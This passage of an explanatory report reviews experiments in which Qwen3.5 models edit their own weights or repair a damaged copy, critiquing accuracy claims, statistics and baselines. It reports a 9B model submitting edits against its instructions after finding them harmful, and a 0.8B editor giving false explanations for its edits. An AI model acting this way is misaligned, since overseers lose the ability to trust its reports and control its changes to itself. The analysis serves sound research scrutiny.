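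The other sessions don't suggest a simple rule either. Session 5 made one layer forget faster, session 6 made nine layers forget more slowly, and neither edit produced a gain in the check. In session 1, the model nearly wiped the long-term memory of seven layers, if their heads resemble the one in the example, but held-out accuracy barely changed. Only session 8 made a mild change to every linear-attention layer. Testing a few other values in all 48 layers would show whether 0.5 is special, and wouldn't require a language model to do any reasoning.

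### How session 2 reversed a direction in the last layer

The edit from session 2 works differently. The model compared hidden states from its finished and unfinished practice answers and used the difference as a direction u. It then applied the direction-removal formula with a = 5 to the two output matrices of layer 63. Each edited matrix's output along u is 1 − 5 = −4 times what it was before, so the edit reverses that component and makes it four times as large. GPT-6 Astra's fix for the small Qwen model was the same kind of edit, with a factor of −5.

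The layers are numbered from 0, so layer 63 is the last one. Qwen made every fourth layer a full-attention layer, including this one, so Session 2's edit does not change the fading memory, and the two successful edits have no weights in common. In the MIT experiment and its follow-ups, fixes in quite different parts of the network also all helped the model finish.

After layer 63, only a final rescaling and the output layer remain before the model produces its next-token probabilities. The researchers' software refused edits to both. An edit to layer 63's output matrices is about as close to them as the rules allowed, and it affects the choice of the next token almost directly. It could, for example, make the marker that ends the reasoning more likely, which would be close to the forced early stopping that the researchers had ruled out. Comparing the next-token probabilities before and after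 the edit would show whether the marker became more likely.

### More answers finish, and the same share of them are right

Both successful edits let more answers finish within 16,384 tokens. The first two rows of this table come from Fan and colleagues, and the other three are arithmetic on their figures:

| Held-out answers | Unedited | Session 2 | Session 8 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct | 57.2% | 61.3% | 63.8% |
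| Ran out of tokens | 33.6% | 28.8% | 26.1% |
| Finished | 66.4% | 71.2% | 73.9% |
| Finished but wrong | 9.2% | 9.9% | 10.1% |
| Correct as a share of finished | 86.1% | 86.1% | 86.3% |

With session 8's edit, the model finishes 7.5 more answers in every hundred. If 86% of those are right, as before, the gain should be about 6.5 points, and the researchers measured 6.6. The edit appears to make the model finish more often, and there is no sign that it makes the finished answers better.

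The 86% figures don't quite prove this, because they describe different sets of answers. The extra answers that the edited model finishes may be harder to get right than the rest, in which case a constant 86% would hide a small improvement. They may also be easier, since some of the model's loops begin after it has found the right result. A fairer comparison would use only problems where both versions finish.

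The share of finished answers that are right stayed constant, which does count in favour of both edits on another point. An edit that simply cut the reasoning short would produce many more wrong answers and lower that share.

Fewer loops can explain at most part of the gain. By the researchers' measure, 5.6% of the unedited model's answers loop, while session 8's edit reduced the share of answers that run out of tokens by 7.5 points. Even if the edit had ended every loop, at least 1.9 points of that reduction would have come from answers that were too long but not repetitive. So the model's explanation that its reasoning gets stuck less is incomplete if "stuck" means looping.

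The net gain combines many changes in both directions. Of the 3,920 pairs of answers, 439 were right only with session 8's edit and 182 only without it. For session 2, the counts were 403 and 246. Many of these changes are noise, because even the unedited model doesn't exactly reproduce its answers when rerun with the same seeds.

### The claim that accuracy "only rises"

In the abstract, Fan and colleagues write that "over eight consecutive sessions its accuracy only rises". They support this with a chart of what they call the model in use, where each submitted edit replaces the one before and a withdrawal changes nothing. Counted this way, accuracy starts at 57.2%, rises to 57.8% after session 1 and 61.3% after session 2, stays there for five sessions, and ends at 63.8% after session 8.

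The numbers are right, but they come from eight attempts at the same task and don't show a model that keeps improving. Every session started from the published weights, so session 8 did not build on session 2's edit, and the order of the sessions doesn't matter.

Three unrelated scores have a one-in-six chance of appearing in ascending order. If the same sessions had run in reverse, the model in use would have jumped to 63.8%, then dropped to 61.3% and 57.8%. The procedure would have allowed this because it compares each new edit only with the unedited model, not with the edit in use. The first step in the actual series is also too small to count as a rise, since the 95% interval for session 1 includes zero.

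A rule that replaced the model in use only when a new edit did better in the reserved check would have kept session 2's edit and ended at 61.3%. Session 2's edit gained 6.6 points in that check and session 8's gained only 2.5, but session 8's edit did better on the researchers' held-out problems, which no session could see.

Session 2's edit did better at a limit of 4,096 tokens, and session 8's did better at 16,384. In both tests the gap is about twice its standard error, assuming the results are independent. The reversal may be due to chance, or it may be real, in which case the best edit depends on how long the user lets the model think.

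### Why the gain itself is solid

The evidence for the gain of 6.6 points is strong, and the problem with the word "rises" doesn't weaken it. Fan and colleagues report all eight sessions, including the five that produced nothing. They also disclose two sessions under an earlier version of the protocol, and no edit was submitted in either. Readers can therefore judge the best result against the number of attempts, which many papers don't allow.

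They had also fixed the statistical test in advance. It estimates how likely the overall gain would be if the average change on each of the 490 problems were equally likely to go up or down. A computer flips the signs of these changes at random 100,000 times and counts how often the result reaches the real gain. For the edits from sessions 2 and 8, none of the 100,000 random versions did, so the p-value is below 0.00001. It is still below 0.0001 when multiplied by eight to allow for choosing the best of eight sessions.

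For session 8, the researchers had planned for a possible second look at the data with eight more answers per problem. Because testing twice raises the chance of a false positive, they required p < 0.0294 at each look instead of 0.05. The first result easily met that threshold, and they never took the second look. They also found eight held-out problems that are reworded practice problems. Both gains remain significant when those problems are excluded.

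Before an edit was tested on the 490 problems, it had to come out ahead on 200 others, which each version answered twice. The three edits gained 4.3, 8.8 and 9.5 points on this smaller test, all more than in the main evaluation, which shows why the larger test was worth running. The researchers then used 16 new seeds to retest the problems that only one version had solved both times. Session 8's edit had been ahead on seven of these problems and behind on none, and it stayed ahead on all seven. Session 2's edit stayed ahead on seven problems and behind on two, so it seems to make some problems harder.

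One weakness is that every edit is compared with the same set of answers from the unedited model. If those answers scored slightly low by chance, all the edits look better than they are. With 3,920 answers, the standard error from this chance variation is below one point, so it can't explain a gain of 6.6 points.

### Comparisons that are missing

The experiment doesn't show how much of the gain came from the model's reasoning and how much from the tests that filter its ideas. Software could draw edits of the same kinds at random, such as a shift of the time-step bias in a random set of layers, and put them through the same tests and check. Some would pass, and if a few of those also gained several points on held-out problems, the filtering would explain much of the gain. This matters most for session 8, where the model chose only which kind of number to change, by how much and in which layers.

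On the model card, Qwen recommends an output length of 32,768 tokens for most queries and 81,920 for very hard maths and programming problems. The main evaluation allowed 16,384, half of the first figure and a fifth of the second. With a longer limit, the unedited model would finish some of the answers it left incomplete. Fewer than a quarter of them would need to finish, with the usual 86% correct, for it to match session 8's score. The edited model would improve too, and the published figures don't show how much of its lead would remain. The edit would still have the advantage of adding no computation per answer, which a longer limit does. But for a user who already follows Qwen's recommendation, the gain could be much smaller than 6.6 points.

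Fan and colleagues sampled at a temperature of 0.6, which Qwen's model card recommends for precise coding work. For general tasks in thinking mode, the card lists a temperature of 1.0 and a presence penalty of 1.5. A presence penalty makes tokens that have already appeared in the answer less likely to appear again. Qwen suggests raising it to reduce endless repetition, but warns that a high value can make the model mix languages and perform slightly worse. Since 5.6% of the unedited model's answers loop, fixing every looping answer this way would gain at most 5.6 points, though a different temperature might help or hurt other answers. Comparing the settings would take little compute and would complement the finding that the small model in the MIT experiment did about as well with thinking switched off.

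**Recall over long texts.** This is where session 8's edit seems most likely to do harm. The fading applies to the whole memory, so a head that forgets clutter faster also forgets useful facts faster, a trade-off that *Linear Attention Architectures* (2026) describes for this type of layer. Yang and colleagues measured both sides of it in models with 1.3 billion weights and no full attention:

| Test | No fading (DeltaNet) | Fading only (Mamba2) | Both mechanisms (Gated DeltaNet) |
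|---|---|---|---|
| Find a pass key in 8,000 tokens of repetitive filler | 98.8% | 30.4% | 91.8% |
| Find a number in 4,000 tokens of essays | 18.6% | 56.2% | 92.2% |

Fading helps when the text is full of competing details, but it hurts when the model has one fact to keep and little else to store. The 27B model's 16 full-attention layers keep a complete record of the text, so they may make up for whatever the other 48 layers lose. A direct test would be easy because the model card already lists the unedited model's scores on two long-text benchmarks, AA-LCR (66.1) and LongBench v2 (60.6).

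The model was told that it would be judged on unseen maths and science problems, but the published results for these three edits cover only maths. An edit that changes every linear-attention layer will also affect coding, translation and conversation. It may help there too, as Astra's edit helped the small model follow instructions, but the 27B model loops far less often.

None of the reported tests checked whether the edited models still refuse dangerous requests. Session 2's edit is worth checking because it strongly reverses a direction in the last layer, and earlier research that the authors cite found that a single direction in the hidden state largely controls whether a model refuses. The reversed direction came from maths answers and may have nothing to do with refusal, but a maths score can't establish that.

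## The repair of a deliberately damaged copy

Five of the eight checked sessions ended without an edit, which could mean either that the model missed a fix or that its weights contained no fault an edit could remove. Fan and colleagues therefore added a task in which a fix was certain to exist. They overwrote a small block of weights in a copy of Qwen3.5-27B with noise, then asked the model to find and repair the damage. Restoring the old values would undo the damage completely, so any failure to repair the copy would be due to the model rather than the task.

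The model's repair raised the copy's accuracy on held-out maths problems from 0% to 33.0%, compared with 58.5% for the base model, which is the model with its published weights. Most of the remaining gap came from the model's changes to undamaged matrices.

### Eight rows of noise

The researchers damaged the MLP output matrix of layer 30. It has 5,120 rows, one for each number in the hidden state. They replaced eight neighbouring rows at a random position, which hold 139,264 weights, or about one in 190,000 of the model's total. The new values were random numbers with a standard deviation 200 times that of the matrix's own weights. The largest weight in those rows went from 0.071 to 10.1.

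They chose this strength before any repair session by testing three levels of noise on 24 easy problems, with four answers to each. The undamaged model got 69.8% right. The copy got 70.8% right with noise at 20 times the matrix's spread, 66.7% at 60 times, and none at 200 times. Moderate noise in eight rows therefore does little or no harm, and accuracy collapses somewhere between 60 and 200 times the spread.

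The collapse probably has to do with how each layer reads the hidden state. The layer first divides each of the hidden state's 5,120 numbers by their root mean square, which keeps the overall size constant. Suppose for simplicity that every number is 1 and the damage turns eight of them into 200. The root mean square is then √((5,112 + 8 × 200²) / 5,120) ≈ 8, so the other 5,112 numbers shrink to an eighth of their normal size. If the eight numbers are 60, the others shrink to 39%, and if they are 20, only to 78%. The real effect is probably weaker, because the hidden state also contains everything that earlier layers wrote.

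The damaged copy's answers fit this account, since it lost the details of the problem. It wrote "less than." without the 100 that should have followed, turned 11/125 into 1/125, and dropped every number from a word problem. It solved none of the 64 practice problems that opened the session. On 29.7% of them, it looped until it ran out of tokens, and its other answers were mostly short, broken text.

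### How the model found layer 30

The researchers told the model that some values in a copy of its weights were corrupt, as might happen after a memory or hardware fault. They didn't say which values were corrupt, where they were or how they had been corrupted. The session had a limit of 20 forward passes, like the eight checked sessions, but no check on reserved problems before the model submitted an edit.

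The model first examined the copy's hidden states. Their size grew from about 0.5 at layer 0 to about 225 at layer 63, so the model guessed that the fault was in the earliest layers. This was weak evidence, because hidden states usually grow with depth in healthy models too, and the model had no healthy copy for comparison. It tried two edits based on the guess and dropped both. After one of them, the share of answers that ran out of tokens rose from 31.2% to 68.8%.

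The model then examined the weights themselves. For each of the 112 MLP and linear-attention output matrices, it divided the largest weight by the median weight, ignoring signs. In layer 30's MLP output matrix, the largest weight was 1,397 times the median. Healthy matrices have large weights too, but this ratio did not exceed 162.3 in any of the others. The model identified the right matrix, but it also wrongly concluded that the corruption was "systematic across nearly all layers", which caused problems later.

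To repair the damage, the model wrote a function that clips weights. If m is the median size of the weights in a matrix and c is a chosen factor, then

w becomes min(max(w, −c m), c m)

In the damaged matrix, m is about 0.0072, so c = 15 gives a cap of 0.108. A weight of 10.1 becomes 0.108, a weight of −3 becomes −0.108, and a weight of 0.05 stays as it is.

The model first tried c = 5 on this matrix and on layer 0 together. In the test, the share of answers that ran out of tokens rose from 37.5% to 81.2%, and the model dropped the edit, although it included the right matrix. The cap of 0.036 that c = 5 gives was probably too low. The damaged rows originally had weights up to 0.071, so the cap also changes healthy weights of normal size. The share of answers that ran out of tokens may also have been a misleading measure. Most of the damaged copy's answers broke off early, so an edit that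 got the copy to reason for longer could also raise that share.

With c = 15, the model clipped 20 matrices. These were the one in layer 30, ten MLP output matrices from layers 0 to 10 (it skipped layer 4), and the nine linear-attention output matrices in those layers. The edited copy got 25% of its test problems right. The model then tried resetting some gating values in the linear-attention layers, but undid this when the result was worse. In a final test at the full token budget, 16 answers went from wrong to right and none from right to wrong. The session reached its time limit with 12 of the 20 forward passes used, and the model submitted the clip.

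### One matrix was enough

Fan and colleagues tested the whole edit and its two parts on the same 200 held-out problems, with one answer to each:

| Version | Problems solved | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Damaged copy | 0 | 0.0% |
| Only the 19 healthy matrices clipped | 1 | 0.5% |
| All 20 matrices clipped (the submitted edit) | 66 | 33.0% |
| Only layer 30's matrix clipped | 110 | 55.0% |
| Base model | 117 | 58.5% |

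Clipping layer 30's matrix alone brings the copy close to the base model. The clipped copy fails 22 problems that the base model solves and solves 15 that the base model fails, a difference that could easily be due to chance. The other 19 clips repair none of the damage and lower the score by 22 points.

After the successful clip, none of the weights in the eight damaged rows has its original value, and the new values are uncorrelated with the old ones. By a rough calculation, about 96% of the weights in those rows are now exactly at the cap, each with the sign the noise gave it. The new values are more accurately described as noise reduced to a harmless size, though Fan and colleagues call them the model's own.

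The published measurements show why that is enough. The norm of the eight rows, which is the square root of the sum of their squared weights, was 3.85 in the base model, 825 after the damage and 39.7 after the repair. The repaired rows are therefore about as strong as noise at 200 × 39.7 / 825 ≈ 9.6 times the matrix's spread. The researchers had already found that noise at 20 times did no measurable harm. So the model only had to stop the eight rows from drowning out the rest, which it could do without working out what they should contain.

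It is less clear why the other 19 clips did so much harm. The whole edit changed 158,399 weights. If about 134,000 of those were in the damaged rows, the other 25,000 or so were undamaged weights that happened to be large, about one in every million weights in the model.

A few large weights can be vital to a model. Subramanian, Akinfaderin and Sehwag (2026), in *Super Weights in LLMs and the Failure of Selective Training*, set a handful of critical weights to zero in OLMo-1B, a small open model. Its perplexity, a measure of how badly a model predicts text, rose 3,663-fold. But zeroing weights chosen by size alone had no measurable effect in five other models, including an older and much smaller Qwen model. Some of the clipped weights in Qwen3.5-27B may be vital, but nobody has tested this.

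In a paired test, two versions of a model answer the same problems with the same random seeds. Such a test of the layer 30 clip alone would probably have exposed the mistake, because the difference is so large. The researchers asked for such tests in the second protocol, but they reported no repair session that used that protocol.

### Why a repair found on text also works on images

Fan and colleagues write in the abstract that the repair restored "over 80% of the original accuracy". That figure is for images, and the repair restored 56% on the maths problems.

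They tested images because the model had developed the repair entirely on text. They took 100 problems from each of six benchmarks and fixed the method of evaluation in advance:

| Benchmark | Task | Damaged | Repaired | Base model | Repaired as a share of base |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MathVista | Maths with charts and pictures | 3% | 67% | 86% | 78% |
| MathVerse | Maths with the problem in the image | 0% | 55% | 76% | 72% |
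| MMStar | General questions about images | 4% | 60% | 73% | 82% |
| HallusionBench | Yes-or-no questions, some on illusions | 14% | 69% | 89% | 78% |
| POPE | Whether an object is in a photo | 23% | 81% | 89% | 91% |
| ScreenSpot-v2 | Click the right item on a screen | 0% | 89% | 93% | 96% |
| All six | | 7.3% | 70.2% | 84.3% | 83% |

The damaged copy often stopped without answering, so it scored well below the 50% expected from guessing on the yes-or-no questions. Across all 600 problems, the model solved 388 only after the repair and 11 only before it.

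This transfer follows from how the model handles images. *Ovis-Embedding* (2026) explains that Qwen3.5 turns an image into visual tokens, inserts them among the text tokens and processes both in the same layers. Qwen3-VL, a related family, also feeds image information in again at several layers, but *Revisiting Change VQA in Remote Sensing* (2026) notes that Qwen3.5 does not. Every token, text or image, therefore goes through the damaged matrix in layer 30, so the noise harms both kinds of task and shrinking it helps both. The image results show that the repair isn't specific to maths, but they aren't evidence of a second ability.

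The repair worked best on tasks that need little reasoning, such as finding a button, and worst on maths. One possible reason is that the unnecessary clips do more harm over a long chain of reasoning, where one mistake can make the answer wrong. The published image results can't settle this because they cover only the full edit, but running the same benchmarks with only layer 30's matrix clipped would.

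### Whether the model "repairs itself"

Fan and colleagues compare the model to "a broken robot that fixes itself without being rebuilt" and to a doctor who falls ill and treats themself, but the model that did the reasoning was undamaged, as in every session. The damaged copy supplied only the test runs and the weights that the undamaged model inspected. It could hardly have done the reasoning itself, since it couldn't copy the numbers in a maths problem correctly.

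The researchers say openly that the healthy model repaired the damaged copy. They had a good reason for this arrangement, because they wanted to test the model's ability to repair weights without also impairing its thinking. But it limits the practical use of the result, since anyone who can run the healthy model already has its weights and can fully restore the copy by replacing the damaged matrix with the original.

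The damage was also easy to detect. The ratio that revealed it grows in proportion to the noise, so at 60 times the matrix's spread it would have been about 420, still far above the 162.3 found elsewhere. At 20 times it would have been about 140, and the damaged matrix would not have stood out, but noise of that strength is harmless. With this type of damage, any fault strong enough to break the model can therefore be found easily by looking for outliers. By contrast, shuffling the weights within a matrix would leave both the largest and the median weight unchanged, so the model's scan would not detect it.

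Fan and colleagues didn't run a simple script as a baseline, but their results include the score one would have reached. A few lines of code could compute the ratio for every output matrix, select the matrix with the highest and clip it at 15 times its median. That same change scored 55.0%, 22 points above the model's submitted repair. The script's author would have to think of looking for outliers and choose a cap, which the model did on its own. The exact cap probably matters little. Noise at 60 times the spread is nearly harmless, so any cap between 15 and about 90 times the median should work on this matrix.

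In the model's favour, it started from a vague report that something was wrong and found the right matrix without a healthy copy to compare it with. Unlike in its direction-removal edits, it had no ready-made function for the repair, and it recovered from several mistakes by testing its ideas. The mention of a hardware fault was a hint, since flipped bits tend to do serious harm only when they change a weight a lot. But the three smaller Qwen3.5 models received the same hint and tools, and none repaired its copy.

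There is also good evidence that the model never read the original weights. Its tools returned only the damaged copy. The four repair sessions weren't sealed, but none of their 233 code runs reached outside the working folder. The repaired values still contained clipped noise, which a model with access to the originals would have had no reason to leave.

All this comes from one session with one fault, so it shows that the model can make such a repair but not how often it succeeds. Fan and colleagues propose varying the location, type and severity of the damage, which would show how often the model finds it and how much accuracy it recovers.

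### Compared with tools built for the purpose

Engineers already use clipping to protect neural networks from hardware faults. *RangeGuard* (2026) describes an earlier method, Ranger, that keeps each layer's outputs within the range observed in normal operation, so a fault can't send a huge number through the network. *Global Clipper* (2024) adapts the idea to transformers that detect objects in images. These methods limit values while the network runs, whereas Qwen3.5-27B clipped the stored weights once.

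Other tools locate the fault and repair it. *LM-Fix* (Tahmasivand, Zahran and colleagues, 2025) runs fixed test inputs through the model while it is undamaged and stores the results. If the same inputs later give different results, the model has changed, and comparing the results layer by layer shows where. Each output of a matrix is a weighted sum of its inputs, so the stored outputs give linear equations that can be solved for the exact original weights. The stored data take up 1.9–5% of the model's memory and can restore up to 50 weights per layer. That is far too few for the 139,264 that the Illinois researchers overwrote, though LM-Fix would very probably have detected the damage.

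Karamat, Saif and Chamon (2025), in *BitFlipScope*, need no such preparation. If h is the hidden state entering a layer and F(h) is what the layer adds to it, they temporarily change the layer's output to

h + α F(h)

They try values of α from 0.6 to 1.4 and measure how well the model predicts text. Changing α slightly makes little difference in a healthy layer, but in a damaged one, predictions get much worse when α is above 1 and better when it is below 1. They then set α to 0 for the damaged layer, which removes its contribution.

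They tested this on Llama 3.2 3B, a small Meta model, with one flipped bit. The fault cut its accuracy on MMLU, a multiple-choice test, from 61% to 3.2%. Switching off the damaged layer brought it back to 51%, recovering 83% of the loss. The repair Qwen3.5-27B submitted recovered 56% of what the damaged copy had lost on maths, and clipping only layer 30's matrix recovered 94%. These percentages can't be used to rank the methods, because the models, faults and tests all differ. Fan and colleagues ran neither tool on their damaged copy.

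BitFlipScope measures each layer's effect on the model's predictions, so it should also detect harmful damage that leaves no unusually large weights. Qwen3.5-27B's scan would miss such damage, but it requires no forward passes and identifies the specific damaged matrix, so a repair can keep the rest of the layer.

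## Smaller models: failures at 2B to 9B, and a 0.8B model that improved

Of the four model sizes that Fan and colleagues tested, only the 27B model improved its own weights or repaired its damaged copy. They conclude that self-rewriting "emerges with scale", meaning that only large enough models can do it. But later in November, four other researchers reported that Qwen3.5-0.8B, the small model from the MIT experiment, had raised its score on a school maths test from 11.8% to 62.2% by editing itself. The program it ran in kept the good edits and discarded the rest, and in some comparisons random edits did just as well.

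### What the 2B, 4B and 9B models did to themselves

Each smaller model had one complete session on its own weights, with the same task and tools as the 27B model.

The 2B model never edited its weights. Nine in ten of its code runs ended in an error, and it never requested a forward pass. It once described itself as "a text model without actual neural network weights". The software ended the session after 160 turns, a limit the models had not been told about.

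The 4B model wrote working code and correctly identified the symptom, but it guessed at the fix. It added random noise to some of its attention weights, and in another edit it cut the query heads of its linear-attention layers from 16 to 8. In all 17 paired tests it ran, the unedited model solved 40–50% of the problems and the edited model solved none. The 4B model still kept adding edits until it had changed 240 tensors (the named matrices and vectors that hold the weights). It withdrew them all when it had one forward pass left.

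The 9B model read its hidden states once and then mostly added noise to its last layers. It tested its edits only on a few problems it already got wrong, so its tests could not reveal a loss of accuracy. It concluded that its changes had "made things worse or had no effect" but submitted them, although its instructions were to submit nothing in that case. On held-out problems its accuracy fell from 47.5% to 0%, because every answer turned into garbled text that ran to the token limit.

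Both models treated their noise as small. Its standard deviation was 0.01, but the weights of a healthy MLP output matrix in the 9B model have a standard deviation of at most 0.0124. If the attention matrices are similar, the noise was about 80% as large as the weights. By comparison, the edit that gained the 27B model 1.1 points changed two matrices by 0.6% and 0.1% of their norm.

| | 2B | 4B | 9B | 27B, first session | 27B, second session |
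|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Token budget per answer | 16,384 | 16,384 | 16,384 | 16,384 | 4,096 |
| Code runs with errors | 90% | 12% | 37% | 25% | 12% |
| Forward passes used | 0 | 19 | 20 | 7 | 20 |
| Hidden-state reads | 0 | 0 | 1 | 2 | 5 |
| Paired tests | 0 | 17 | 18 | 5 | 15 |
| Tensors changed | 0 | 240 | 23 | 10 | 2 |
| Decision | No edit | Withdraw | Submit | Withdraw | Submit |
| Held-out accuracy | – | – | 47.5% to 0% | – | 57.2% to 58.3% |
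| Steps reached, of six | 0 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 |

No model improved itself at the token budget that all four sizes shared. The 27B model's first session ran out of time after seven forward passes; in a similar session, each pass took about half an hour. The model had based its edit on a direction that it estimated from a single pair of answers, and it withdrew the edit when a broader test showed no gain. All its successes came later, when answers were capped at 4,096 tokens to make tests quicker. The smaller models never had a session with that cap, but they probably didn't need one, because the 4B and 9B models had time for nearly all their forward passes and used them badly.

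### The repair task is a fairer comparison

In the repair task, each model size had one session under the same limits. The researchers damaged the smaller models in the same way as the 27B model, at the same relative depth. None of the damaged copies could solve a held-out problem.

The 2B model failed much as before. Its code raised an error 99% of the time, and it never read a weight.

The 4B model inspected the hidden states of a copy it had already edited. Its own calculation overflowed, producing a number too large for the format, and it mistook this for a fault in the hidden states. It then identified layer 21, the first layer its code had printed, as the damaged layer, but the damage was in layer 15. The model added noise to many output matrices, replaced it with much weaker noise, and submitted the result, although its last nine tests had shown no improvement over the damaged copy.

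While adding noise to every MLP output matrix, the 9B model's code printed the standard deviation of each. The damaged matrix's was 0.0985, eight times as high as any other. This was enough to identify the damage, but the model wrote nothing about it. After 17 tests with no problems solved, it submitted changes to the decay parameters of six layers between 24 and 30, well away from the damage.

These models would have needed more than a little extra luck to make the repair. The 27B model calculated a similar statistic, noticed that one matrix stood out, and acted on it. One session per size isn't enough to tell how often each model would succeed, but based on the records of what they did, the models very likely differ in skill.

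### What the six-step score measures

To support the claim about scale, Fan and colleagues gave each session one point for each of six steps:

1. Fewer than half of its code runs raise an error.
2. It runs at least one forward pass.
3. It runs at least one paired test.
4. It reads its hidden states at least once.
5. It acts on what its tests show.
6. Its edit makes the model significantly better on new problems.

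The models, in order of size, scored 0, 3, 4 and 6 on their own weights and 0, 3, 3 and 6 on the damaged copies.

The steady climb is less informative than it looks. Models got points for completing steps 2 to 4, whether or not the steps were useful. The 9B model got a point for tests that could not detect harm, and the 4B model got one for the hidden-state read that led it to the wrong layer. The fifth step has no numerical rule, so the researchers had to judge it from each session's tests and final decision. They reasonably gave the 4B model no point for withdrawing a bad edit late, but gave the 27B model one for withdrawing a useless edit sooner.

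The models also had different numbers of attempts. The 27B model's score on its own weights is the better of two sessions. It had twelve sessions on itself in total, counting the later series and two trial sessions before that series but excluding one session that the researchers stopped. Three of the twelve led to significant gains on held-out problems, of 1.1, 4.0 and 6.6 points. If each smaller model also had a one-in-four chance per session, the probability that all three would fail in their only session would be 0.75³, or 42%. The final results alone are therefore weak evidence about the effect of size.

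The researchers started a second 9B session but stopped it after 55 turns because the model had never read its hidden states and was editing its weights as the 4B model did. This suggests that the complete 9B session was fairly typical, though the second session isn't a full repeat because the researchers ended it for going badly.

Fan and colleagues describe the effect of size more carefully in their discussion than in the abstract, writing that scale adds "the experiment around the edit rather than the edit itself". If this is right, a small model might improve its own weights when something else runs the experiments.

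### A 0.8B model in a loop that does the testing

Guoming Ling and three colleagues, at Carnegie Mellon University and MilkThink, built such an arrangement in *Self-WSP*. Qwen3.5-0.8B plays two roles. As the editor, with thinking switched off, it proposes changes to its weights. As the solver, with thinking switched on, it answers maths questions. A fixed program does everything else:

1. The editor sees a list of the 318 tensors it may change, along with the model's recent results on practice questions.
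2. It picks one or two tensors, and the program shows it their mean, their standard deviation, the norms of their rows and columns, and up to 64 of their values.
3. The editor fills in a form. It names a block of weights, one of seven operations, such as "multiply by" or "add", and a number, and gives a short reason.
4. The program applies the edit to a copy of the weights, and the solver answers two separate batches of practice questions with it.
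5. If the two batches together gain enough correct answers and neither gets worse, the copy replaces the current weights for both roles.

Unlike in the Illinois sessions, every edit that passes also changes the model that proposes the next one.

Ling and colleagues ran the loop with two interfaces. The main difference is the order of the list.

| | Shuffled | Ordered |
|---|---|---|
| Order of the list | Random | By layer, starting at layer 0 |
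| Practice questions per batch | 32 | 128 |
| Extra correct answers needed | 1 | 3 |
| Rounds, from the original model | 3 | 4 |
| Valid edits tried per round | 4, 6 and 12 | 8 |

The shuffled interface required only one extra correct answer in 64 to keep an edit. A gain that small is well within chance, so edits that had no effect or were slightly harmful often passed. Accuracy on a separate set of validation questions fell in more than 40% of the rounds in which the program kept an edit. The researchers designed the ordered interface after seeing these results.

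They started 12 or 24 runs in each setting. The program scored every round on the validation questions, which the editor never saw, and picked the best round of each run. Only the three runs with the largest validation gains went on to the full tests, GSM8K and MATH-500. Runs that started from the original weights and used the ordered interface reached 61.0% on GSM8K and 24.7% on MATH-500. The highest scores, 62.2% and 32.2%, came from continuing the best models from the shuffled interface under the ordered one.

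These scores are the method's best results. To measure a typical result, Ling and colleagues also chose six runs per test before the search began and evaluated them regardless of how they performed. On average, those runs gained 24.7 points on GSM8K, from a starting score of 11.8%, and 7.7 points on MATH-500, from 7.0%. The GSM8K average obscures a split in the results. On the validation score, eleven of the 24 runs gained more than 23 points and the other thirteen gained less than 10.

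Running the loop longer mostly helped the lucky cases. One model went from 8.3% to 25.4% to 32.2% on MATH-500, and the last step changed just two numbers. Among the continued runs the researchers had chosen in advance, the best GSM8K model fell from 53.3% to 51.6% over its last four rounds. On MATH-500, one run gained three points over its last eight rounds, one ended where it started, and one fell from 28.4% to 23.4%.

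Here too, switching thinking off is an easier way to raise scores. Yang, Wang and Bai (2026), in *Steering Out of the Loop*, measured 58.1% on GSM8K and 48.6% on MATH-500 for the unedited model with thinking off. The best self-edited model scores four points higher on GSM8K but 16 points lower on MATH-500, and an ordinary run scores far lower on both. The editor itself was already working with thinking off when it made its edits.

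Yang, Wang and Bai also propose a test for whether an edit adds ability or only lets the model use ability it already had. They took the problems on which the unedited model always ran out of tokens and had it try each one 32 times under eight different settings, for example with thinking off or with a forced end to the reasoning. They counted a problem as within reach if the model then solved it at least once. After GPT-6 Astra edited the model, 97.7% of its correct answers to these problems on MATH-500 were to ones within reach. That figure is not conclusive alone, because it was about as high for a copy of the model that had learned from a 9B model's solutions. But the edited model also solved fewer of the problems beyond reach than the unedited model did with thinking off. Nobody has applied this test to a self-edited model. The result would probably be similar, since almost every answer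 that the self-edits corrected was one the original model had never finished.

### Copied numbers and false explanations

To make the 61.0% model, the editor picked layer 0 and opened the first two tensors on the list, the layer's input normalisation weights and its 16 log decay rates. It multiplied 16 of the normalisation weights by −1.979, the mean of the log decay rates, and added the same number to all the log decay rates. Correct answers rose from 12 to 78 in one batch of 128 practice questions and from 20 to 87 in the other.

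According to the editor's explanation, someone had mistakenly multiplied the weights by −1.9795, and the edit would undo this. No such mistake had happened, and the edit multiplied the weights by that number, when undoing the mistake would have required dividing by it.

Depending on the setting, 9–28% of the numbers in valid edits were statistics that the editor had just read and reused as a factor or an amount to add. Many explanations were empty or described a different block of weights. One consisted entirely of the sentence "The cost of one chair is $11," which the editor had copied from the solver's answer to a practice question.

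The order of the list strongly influenced which layers the editor chose. The editor aimed 62% of its valid edits at layer 0 when the list started with that layer, but only 2.9%, slightly less than layer 0's share of the list, when the order was random. All 15 of the top models from the ordered interface have changed log decay rates in layer 0, and none of the nine from the shuffled interface do. The researchers had sorted the list in the most natural way, which happened to put a useful target near the top.

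The editor made 11,580 proposals, and the program rejected 69% as invalid, usually because they repeated an earlier edit or rescaled a whole tensor, which the instructions forbade. The program kept 12% of the valid ones, or roughly 430. The editor never removed a direction or wrote a short formula, although the form allowed both and they were the only operations that could make a structured change.

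Ahmed (2026), in *Can an LLM Actually Reason and Program about Neural Network's Weights*, notes that an edit which improves a benchmark may come from search rather than understanding. That describes these runs well. The editor supplied many guesses that took little compute, and the program selected the best ones, which is not how a model that really understood its weights would work.

### Random edits as a control

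If luck and selection explain the gains, random edits should do about as well. Ling and colleagues tested this by replacing the editor with a program that drew the tensor, block, operation and number at random. It used the same selection rules as the shuffled interface and tried the same number of valid edits in each round.

| Method | GSM8K | MATH-500 |
|---|---|---|
| Unedited model | 11.8% | 7.0% |
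| Best single random edit | 22.3% | 14.0% |
| Astra's simpler edit | 22.0% | 13.8% |
| Random search, same budget | 32.8% | No improvement |
| Random search, about 70% more edits | – | 13.6% |
| Self-editing, shuffled | 31.9% | 17.3% |
| Self-editing, ordered | 61.0% | 24.7% |
| Self-editing, continued | 62.2% | 32.2% |
| Astra's stronger edit | 66.9% | 49.5% |

(The shuffled row gives the first group of 24 runs for each test. A second group on MATH-500 reached 22.0%.)

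On GSM8K, random search matched self-editing, and the two methods had a similar spread of results across runs. On MATH-500, random search found no improvement with the same budget. With more edits, it reached 13.6% by setting 256 rows of one linear-attention layer to zero. Self-editing was therefore somewhat better than random search on MATH-500, the harder test, but the researchers could not identify why.

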